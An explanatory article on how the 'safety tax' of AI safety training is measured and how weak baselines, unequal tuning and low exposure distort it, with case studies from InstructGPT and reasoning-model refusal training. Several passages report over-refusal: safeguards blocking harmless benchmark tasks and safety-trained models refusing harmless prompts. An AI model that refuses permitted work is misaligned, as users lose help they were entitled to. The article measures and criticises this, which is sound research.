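# Weak safe baselines and inflated estimates of the safety tax

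## What is the safety tax, and what is it measured against?

The safety tax is the loss in capability, helpfulness or user satisfaction that people attribute to making an AI system safer. Researchers also call it the alignment tax, where alignment means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. After safety training, a model may score lower on a mathematics test, refuse harmless requests, or please its users less than a more permissive rival. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to release the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning the system takes away all of its performance. Any estimate between those extremes comes from comparing a safer version of a system with a less safe one.

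In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests on dangerous subjects such as hacking and stop the main model from answering them. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and runs with fewer of these safeguards. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computer tasks, and Mythos scored 60.9%. The additional safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points compared with the same model running fewer of them.

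Mythos is an unusually clean baseline for the less safe side of the comparison, because it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Fable. Fable's safeguards make the safe side less clean. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The 66 tasks cover subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, and by paddo's reading none involves cybersecurity. The classifiers intervened on harmless work that a more accurate classifier would have let through. So the 5.1 points measure the performance lost to one classifier at one stage of its development, and protection against hackers might lower the score by less. The gap is also small, equal to three or four tasks. With a standard error of about two points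 per model, it is a little under two standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent, so Anthropic's account of which tasks caused the gap is better evidence for it than the statistics are.

### Performance, development and time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the early assistant InstructGPT, separated three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores on some capability than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having the original model and having a version aligned enough to release. Leike put that delay at about nine months for GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, and at about three months once the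 team could reuse its data and code.

Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in computing power. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one to regain its old score, it uses twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, a figure that includes the one answer the model would have written anyway.) The measure is attractive because it converts directly into money.

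The performance tax and the development tax depend on each other. A team can often recover lost performance with more experiments, better data or longer training, so a performance figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much effort the team put into avoiding the loss.

### The usual formula

Most researchers measure the tax by subtracting benchmark scores, and Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, could find no earlier mathematical definition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the subtraction out for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer:

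safety tax = max(0, J(reference version) − J(safe version))

Here J is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics, coding or logic. The reference version is the model before safety training, and the safe version is the model after it. If the reference version scores 80 and the safe version scores 74, the tax is 6 points. Because of the floor at zero, the tax is zero when the safe version scores higher than the reference, although Leike allows for a negative tax in that case.

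Sun and colleagues write that this definition "directly attributes the reasoning degradation" to safety alignment, but subtraction cannot establish that. The formula measures one safe version of the model, trained on a certain dataset, at a certain learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and for a certain time. If any of those choices was poor, the tax includes the resulting damage as well as whatever loss safety itself required.

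A developer or regulator usually wants to know the attainable tax, the smallest loss possible at a given safety level and a given development budget. One way to picture it is to plot every version a developer could build, with safety on one axis and capability on the other. The versions that nobody can improve on safety without losing capability, or the reverse, form the Pareto frontier. The attainable tax is the drop in capability from the reference version to the frontier at the chosen level of safety. The usual formula gives the drop to whichever version a study happened to train, and a version that falls short of what the same effort could have achieved is a weak safe baseline. (The term also covers a safe version that users could not easily reach.)

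Young derives such a frontier in theory by treating safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. When the two directions are at right angles, training can raise safety without reducing that capability. The derivation assumes that models store these properties as straight directions, and Young offers it as a source of predictions to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, ties the losses to "particular training and evaluation protocols" and recommends measuring safety, user preference and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness has to fall.

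### How developers make a safe version and test it

A newly built language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, and much safety training uses the same methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, reports that InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 human-written examples, while modern systems often train on millions.

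Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people ranking several answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training is on-policy because the assistant learns from text it generates during training, whereas ordinary SFT uses fixed examples.

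LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-8 addition has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million, which limits how much training can change the model.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The simplest method is SFT on harmful prompts paired with refusals. For reasoning models, the examples often include reasoning that identifies the harm, followed by the refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training set, made models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding too many made the models refuse safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones.

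Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, and gets a lecture on ethics. Ordinary capability tests tend to miss over-refusal because, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out, their questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. Over-refusal tests therefore use questions that sound sensitive but are safe to answer.

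An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares the users' behaviour or ratings. Companies use these tests to learn whether a change pleases people, which benchmark scores don't measure. In a common variant for language models, one person sees answers from both versions side by side and picks the better one.

### Early measurements

The first careful measurements found small taxes or none in large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a general concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, and tested it with a very light intervention, a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Models of different sizes were given the same programming problems with and without the prompt. Small models did noticeably worse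 with it, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better.

On Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the prompt imposed a small tax at every model size. Changing the question format moved Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, so a comparison that let the format vary could have shown a tax, or a bonus, several times the size of the real tax. Askell and colleagues also warned that heavier interventions might impose a larger tax than a prompt.

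InstructGPT was one such heavier intervention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied SFT and then RLHF to GPT-3, and the resulting model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They called this loss an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing in pretraining text, the general text from which GPT-3 had originally learned. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model also trained for a step on predicting that text. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on each test's own scale from 0 to 100. In the first three rows, the prompt included worked examples.

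| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning about a paragraph) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, without worked examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

A study that stopped at the middle version would have reported a tax of 17.8 points on SQuADv2. Adding the pretraining text eliminated that tax and cut the tax on translation from about 13 points to about 3. The reference version was the same throughout, and raters liked the model trained with the pretraining text as much as the one trained without it. But on DROP without worked examples, the tax fell only from 14 points to 12.

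Adding the pretraining text also doubled the length of the reinforcement learning, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. The development tax was modest, since training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, one measure of alignment, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% with RLHF alone, then fell to 69% with the pretraining text. The two safe versions were therefore not quite equally aligned, and a strict comparison of their taxes would have to account for the difference.

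Before finding the repair, the team also tried strengthening a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In a smaller model, even raising the penalty to a hundred times its normal value did not fully remove the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Had they tried only the penalty, they could reasonably have concluded that the tax was hard to remove. Later work has also reported losses in newer systems. For example, *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) reports them in reasoning models.

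### Three disadvantages for the safe version

The disadvantage in the InstructGPT case is poor tuning, which developers sometimes accept knowingly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards were deliberately cautious and "still stricter than would be ideal" so that it could release the model both safely and soon. Scores from that month therefore reflect some performance lost to the quick release.

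A safe version can also be hard to reach. Suppose a chatbot has a stricter mode for medical questions, but the switch is four menus deep and 2% of users turn it on. Some of the other 98% may dislike the mode, and many will never have found it. With the Claude models, the safe version is easier to get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can have the safeguarded Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos, so comparing user numbers could make the safe version look more popular than it is.

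The remaining disadvantage is that the safe option is not the default. Suppose a coding assistant can ask for permission before it deletes files, but the company ships it with that option off. Many users will leave it off because people tend to stay with whatever is already selected (the default effect). If the company had shipped it with the option on, many of the same users might have left it on.

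### Who relies on the estimates

Developers use tax estimates to decide which safety methods to adopt. Ouyang and colleagues expected that a technique with a high tax might never be used, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor. In such a market, developers could reject a method over a few points of performance loss that better tuning would have avoided.

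The estimates can influence whether regulators require a safeguard at all. Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on everyone. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, such as coordination among developers, and finding ways to reduce it. A regulator choosing between a mandate and more research funding needs to know the attainable tax, which is the tax a competent developer would face. A score from a hasty first version of the safeguard could make the mandate look too burdensome.

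Product teams and their customers use similar figures to choose models and settings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for this purpose that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Teams also draw conclusions from the market, where the effect of safety is harder to isolate. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. The restrictions blocked some legitimate uses, but the products differed in several other ways, and Leike treated the link between restrictions and adoption as only a correlation.

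## How does a weak safe alternative inflate the measured cost?

A measured safety tax is the reference version's capability score minus the safe version's, and either version may have scored below its best. R* is the highest capability score a developer could get from the reference version on a given budget. S* is the highest score a developer could get from a safe version on the same budget, at a fixed level of safety. The attainable tax is R* − S*, but researchers observe only R and S, the scores of the two versions they happened to train or download.

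Call the gap between a version's best possible score and its tested score its shortfall. Then R is R* minus the reference version's shortfall, and S is S* minus the safe version's shortfall. Subtracting one from the other gives:

measured tax = R − S = attainable tax + safe version's shortfall − reference version's shortfall

This is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever caused the shortfalls. The table works it through with invented scores.

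| Case | Best reference | Tested reference | Best safe | Tested safe | Attainable tax | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safe version | 80 | 79 | 78 | 68 | 2 | 11 |
| Weak reference version | 80 | 70 | 78 | 77 | 2 | −7 |
| Both equally weak | 80 | 70 | 78 | 68 | 2 | 2 |

With a weak safe version, nine of the 11 points of measured cost come from the comparison (the safe version's shortfall of 10 minus the reference version's shortfall of 1). With a weak reference version, safety training appears to raise capability by 7 points when it actually costs 2. Sun and colleagues' formula has a floor of zero, so it would turn that −7 into a tax of zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax by the same subtraction without a floor, so a reader would at least see the odd negative number. If both versions are equally weak, their shortfalls happen to cancel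 and the estimate is correct.

The level of safety has to stay fixed throughout. A developer who regains capability by letting more harmful answers through has built a less safe version without reducing the safe version's shortfall in capability.

### A reference version that missed some training

Sun and colleagues' results show how the reference version can fall short. Their training method, SAVeR², combines safety training with practice on mathematics, coding and general problems, but their reference version is the original reasoning model, which did not get that extra practice. After SAVeR², the average score on five capability tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smallest they report in full. It fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion model. Their formula gives average taxes of zero, 0.7 and zero, respectively.

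Isolating the safety tax requires comparison with a model trained on the same practice problems but without the safety training. Sun and colleagues use such a "reasoning-only baseline" to define the tax of a single training step mathematically, but they compare their headline scores with the original model's.

One of their experiments suggests how large this effect could be. When they removed the practice problems from SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and from 33.7 to 30.1 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The original model scored 39.8 on LiveCodeBench, so subtracting the safe model's score gives a tax of 6.0 points. If the original model would have gained as much from the practice as the safe model did, the tax is 9.6 points. It might have gained less, since some of the practice may only have repaired damage from the safety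 training.

### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Training both versions with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps may not make a comparison fair, because the best settings for one method can be poor for another. Identical settings can therefore produce very different shortfalls.

LoRA is a well-studied case. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. At their best rates, the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a common mistake is to switch to LoRA, keep the old learning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. A team that did this while training a safe version of a model could mistake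 the effect of a poor learning rate for a safety tax.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an error can be. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with ordinary LoRA and with proposed improvements to it, at eight learning rates. At the lowest rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8. With each method at its best learning rate, ordinary LoRA scored 75.51 and the top variant scored 75.59, a difference of about one question. Nearly all of the 11-point gap at the lowest rate therefore arose because ordinary LoRA was 22.7 points below its own best score, while LoRA-GA was at most 11.5 points below its best.

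Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, offer an explanation based on curvature, meaning how sharply the slope of the training error changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots the low point, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the highest curvature. They found much higher curvature at the start of training for three LoRA variants than for ordinary LoRA, and one of them, PiSSA, needed a learning rate about ten times lower. Safety training changes the examples and often the objective, both of which affect curvature. A learning rate that works well for teaching a model mathematics may therefore work badly for teaching it refusals while preserving its mathematical ability.

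Some differences remain even after careful tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that decide how to change a model's weights at each step. By changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, they made AdamW, the standard optimizer, up to twice as fast on a small model. They concluded that many reported twofold speedups over AdamW were due to a weak baseline. But after they tuned all the optimizers, the best new ones were still up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A safety tax might likewise shrink from 11 points to 2 with tuning, and then shrink no further.

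Papers on safety training use "fair" in several senses. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) cut the training data of competing methods to 1,000 examples to match its own budget, which may handicap methods designed for more data. *SafeGene* (2026) gave every method the same 9,000 task examples, plus the same 3,000 safety examples where a method needed them, but took the competing methods' other settings from their original papers or code. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also kept each competing method's original settings, then retrained one of them, SafePath, on ThinkSafe's own prompts. SafePath still gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the amount of data does not explain that gap. These controls are reasonable, but published settings were chosen for other models or other data, so copying them doesn't give each method an equal chance of running with settings that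 suit it.

### Twenty tries against one

Training the reference version more times than the safe version can inflate the measured safety tax even when the two methods are equally good. Suppose each training run of either version is equally likely to score anywhere from 60 to 80. A team that trains the safe version once can expect a score of 70. If it trains the reference version 20 times with different settings and keeps the best result, it can expect about 79. On average, it will report a tax of about 9 points when the true tax is zero.

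If a single run has probability F of scoring at or below some value, then n independent runs all do so with probability Fⁿ. In the example, one run has a 5% chance of beating 79, so the best of 20 runs has a 64% chance.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to estimate the expected best score for any number of runs up to the number a team has actually done. It compares two programs that classify the sentiment of a sentence, a simple statistical model and a neural network. The simple model had the higher expected best score up to about ten runs, after which the neural network did. Because the better method can depend on the number of runs, an attainable tax means little unless that budget is stated.

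*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that running more experiments raises the chosen model's expected score on the final test, provided that scores on the data used for choosing predict scores on that test. It also notes that researchers usually don't report how many experiments they ran. In a safety study, the reference version may be a commercial release that its developer spent months tuning, while the safe version is a small team's first attempt.

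Safety training often adds settings of its own, so even equal numbers of runs can favour one side. SAVeR², for instance, has adjustable weights for its different safety rewards, which Sun and colleagues left at 1 by default. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared tuning only the learning rate of the optimizer Adam with tuning more of its settings. On image and text classification, tuning only the learning rate worked better on average for budgets of up to 16 runs, but tuning more settings worked better on several tasks with larger budgets. A safe version with more settings may likewise need more runs to get as close to its best performance as a version with fewer settings.

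A score that has stopped improving is some evidence that the remaining shortfall is small, but the ranking of methods can take longer to settle. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tried 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm-dataset pair. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms settled more gradually.

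### Users who never meet the safe version

In a product test, the score might be average user satisfaction, and the best safe score is what a well-made safe version would earn if its intended users could easily find and keep it. The safe version's shortfall then includes the effect of users who never found it or who lost it when an update reset their settings. But if people tried it and left because they disliked it, their dislike is a real drawback of at least that version.

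Suppose an assistant has an average satisfaction score of 70. A new safe mode raises the score by 5 points among people who use it, but the pop-up that advertises it annoys everyone and lowers the average by 1 point. If everyone used the mode, the average would be 74, and the attainable tax would be −4, a benefit. If only 10% of users find it, the average is 70 + 0.5 − 1 = 69.5, so the company measures a tax of half a point on a feature that could have raised satisfaction by 4.

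Without the pop-up, low exposure would only have shrunk the benefit from 5 points to 0.5, and it would have shrunk a real cost in the same way. Statisticians call this dilution. On its own it makes any effect look smaller, so a company could also use it to make a disliked safeguard look harmless. The retailer Wayfair describes an A/B test of a feature that summarised customer reviews. The standard analysis found no effect, but only about 34% of the customers assigned to the feature had seen it.

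Dilution also makes effects much harder to detect. According to a formula from the delivery company DoorDash, if one user in three is exposed, the average effect falls to a third and the test needs nine times as many users to detect it equally well. The usual remedy is to analyse only the users the change could have affected, then convert the result into an effect on all users. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes this method.

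That conversion needs care when users choose whether to adopt the change. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Compliance bias in mobile experiments* (2018) gives the example of a game update that the keenest players may install first. People who seek out a safe mode are probably unusual too, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to everyone else's. Spotify's *Treatment effect* warns that an estimate from exposed users does not apply directly to the whole population.

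### Who gains from an unfair comparison

Researchers who propose a new safety method benefit if the simple method they compare it with reduces performance much more, because their result is then easier to publish. In Sun and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² lost 0.7 points on average, while a version that used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, with a reward only for safe responses lost 3.8. Part of that difference may come from the mathematics and coding practice that SAVeR² included. Many estimates of how much simple safety methods reduce performance come from papers like this one, which aim to improve on those methods.

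This can happen without dishonesty. A team may spend months on its own method and an afternoon on a rival's, and reviewers may not object. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), a paper on learning from linked database tables, says that its field still accepts comparisons between methods tuned in different ways. It acknowledges that its own team had also copied baseline results from other papers. Unreliable findings can also bring more recognition. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, cites evidence that findings that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that hold up.

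A company that opposes a safeguard benefits when the safeguard is badly designed. If a regulator proposes filters for dangerous chemistry, the company can cite a filter that blocks school homework as evidence against the rule. The company may also be the only one able to build a better filter and test it on real users, so outsiders would struggle to show that blocking homework was avoidable.

People who promote a safeguard have the opposite interest, because a weak reference version makes the safeguard seem to reduce capability little or not at all. A vendor could compare its new, safer model with last year's release and report that the safeguard caused no loss in capability, when a year of general improvement had hidden the loss. Because published estimates can be wrong in either direction, readers can't correct them by assuming that they are all too high. Readers need to know how much effort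 went into each side of the comparison. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends tuning a baseline as carefully as the method under study.

### Can anyone know the attainable tax?

Nobody can observe S*, because that would require trying every way of building a safe assistant. A critic might conclude that the attainable tax is unknowable and that any disappointing result can be blamed on poor tuning.

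Each safe version built sets an upper bound on the attainable tax. Suppose the reference version scores 80 at its best and the first safe version scores 68. The attainable tax is then at most 12 points. If another team reaches 75 with the same budget and the same level of safety, the bound falls to 5, and a score of 77 lowers it to 3. Later attempts can lower the bound further but cannot raise it. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), a study of neural networks that simulate physical systems, applies the same logic to its own tuning. It treats the improvement found so far over a fixed baseline as only a lower bound on what further tuning might achieve.

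If someone finds a reference version that scores higher, the ceiling rises by the same amount. This is no problem for a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to an existing model, because that model is the alternative. But a general claim about the cost of safety needs a well-tuned reference version as well.

Luck can also make the ceiling look too low, particularly when many teams compete on a small test and report their best result. AIME 2024, one of the mathematics tests that Sun and colleagues used, has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Testing on new questions would show whether the improvement was real.

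Failed attempts to reduce a safety tax don't establish a minimum for it. If many teams fail, the case that safety requires the tax becomes stronger, but they may all have been adjusting the wrong thing. For instance, the InstructGPT team couldn't remove the performance drop on SQuADv2 with a stronger penalty, but mixing in pretraining text removed it.

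## How much of the loss in reasoning models comes from the training recipe?

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied that name to reasoning models after finding that refusal training could halve a model's test scores. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had made by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on examples of long reasoning. That training raised the model's scores in mathematics and science but also made it far more willing to help with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues tried to restore its safety with SFT on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

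They compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which an earlier team built, the reasoning runs to several paragraphs and considers why the request is harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

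| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the average by 30.9 points, and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than Qwen had before it was trained to reason.

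DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, while SafeChain left them at almost twice Qwen's rate, so SafeChain's smaller tax doesn't show that it would reduce accuracy less at the same level of safety. The average also gives a third of its weight to AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. The model answered three fewer of them correctly after SafeChain training, which accounts for nearly half of SafeChain's 7.1-point tax.

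Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Both models lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. The first, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, lost one point with SafeChain, or two questions out of 198, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO32B, lost eight points with SafeChain, and this loss can't be counted as a tradeoff for safety because the model's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

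### A single recipe

Huang and colleagues trained every version with full fine-tuning, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and five passes through the examples. They report no search for better settings, although each DirectRefusal run took only ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs. Their 30.9-point tax is therefore an upper bound on the lowest tax attainable, and probably well above it.

The choice of examples may have added to the loss. Every prompt was harmful, so the model never practised answering anything during safety training. SafeChain's full dataset has 40,000 prompts, including harmless ones, but Huang and colleagues drew their 1,000 examples only from the harmful part. They noted that their result contradicted SafeChain, which reported better reasoning on some tests after training on the full dataset. The missing harmless prompts are one possible reason for the disagreement.

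*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) suggests another explanation. The standard software for two coding tests started each answer for the model with a line introducing a Python script. This forced models that would have refused to write code, and made reasoning models skip their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the line raised the scores of SafeChain's safety-trained models and lowered those of the original models, so they removed it from their own tests. They also report that without the line, fully fine-tuned models often refuse these coding problems. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may therefore come from models refusing problems they could still have solved.

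### Changing fewer directions in the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept DirectRefusal but replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to W + (α/r)BA. Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, r is the rank (the number of columns in B), and α scales the change. At rank 1, the change responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output.

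They argue that a change this small should be enough to teach refusal, because earlier studies found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can largely control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning changes many more directions. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its changes had a stable rank (a rough count of the directions that carry most of a change) of about 40 to 100. They argue that most of these directions don't help the model refuse and disturb weights it needs for reasoning.

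The results fit the argument. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With LoRA, the models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the fully fine-tuned versions and kept most of their reasoning ability. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on AIME and coding, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests. LoRA with rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Changing only 16 of the largest model's 48 layers worked nearly as well as changing them all, as long as the 16 came from the middle.

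Xue and Mirzasoleiman also derived a bound on forgetting in a simplified model where the old skill and the new one are both linear maps. If LoRA's rank is high enough to learn the new skill, then:

error on the old skill ≤ C × (r − r_new) / d_old + a negligible term

C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, r_new is the rank that the new skill needs, and d_old is roughly the number of directions that the old skill occupies. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and a developer uses rank 5. If reasoning occupies about 120 directions, the error is at most about 3% of C. If it occupies 15 directions, the error could reach 27% of C. In the same simplified model, full fine-tuning wipes out the old skill, with an error of at least C.

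The bound implies that LoRA should protect simple skills less well, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a result consistent with this. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse harmful requests, LoRA no longer balanced refusal and instruction following well. They suggest that following instructions occupies fewer directions than reasoning does, but they did not measure this. The chat model was also much smaller than the three reasoning models, so its size could be the cause.

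They used Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but one rate is unlikely to suit both, because Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. If the rate was too high for full fine-tuning, it caused some of the damage that they attribute to high-rank changes. They also ran LoRA for ten passes and full fine-tuning for five, and scored the model after each pass, so LoRA had twice as many chances to produce a good version.

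Their safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they would not detect over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* includes a version of the same experiment that also tests harmless prompts. With DirectRefusal and LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 4.7 points of reasoning, the largest loss among seven models. After training, it gave harmful answers to under 1% of the forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, down from 54%, but it also refused 50% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal test, up from 0.4%. LoRA limited the loss in mathematics and science, but the model still became much less helpful.

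### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain barely affected the DeepSeek model's GPQA score because its examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled the model's own output. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a training method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. SFT raises the probability of every word in an example, so unfamiliar phrasing trains the model towards a new style of thinking as well as towards refusal.

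Before training, Xie and colleagues give the model the reasoning from each example and ask it to "Express this reasoning in your own words". They do the same with the final answer. If a rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or comments on the task, they keep the original text. They then apply ordinary SFT with Huang and colleagues' settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wording.

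The table shows their results for s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are other safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, and both include reasoning about whether the request is harmful.

| Dataset | Reasoning, ordinary SFT | Reasoning, rewritten | Share of loss recovered | Safe responses, ordinary SFT | Safe responses, rewritten |
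|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With DirectRefusal, most of the 39-point loss came from the wording of the examples. Rewriting them also made the model slightly weaker against jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), with safe responses falling from 98.8% to 91.2%. With R1-ACT, the safety average obscures a failure on BeaverTails, the source of Huang and colleagues' harmful prompts, where the model still gave harmful answers 40% of the time with either wording.

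The number of examples mattered too. Xie and colleagues trained the model on subsets of 100, 300 and 600 ordinary DirectRefusal examples, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. In a separate experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they increased the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%.

Xie and colleagues then reduced the training set to ten examples. Ten from DirectRefusal gave 89.3% safe responses, compared with 99.5% for the full 1,000, and ten from STAR-1 gave 98.2%, almost the same as the full STAR-1 set. The model seems to have already been able to refuse and to have needed only a little training to do so. But the training also made it refuse harmless prompts. It answered all of XSTest's harmless prompts before training, but only 52% after training on ten DirectRefusal examples and 30% after ten from STAR-1. They give no reasoning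 scores for these versions, so it is unclear whether such short training would have avoided the safety tax.

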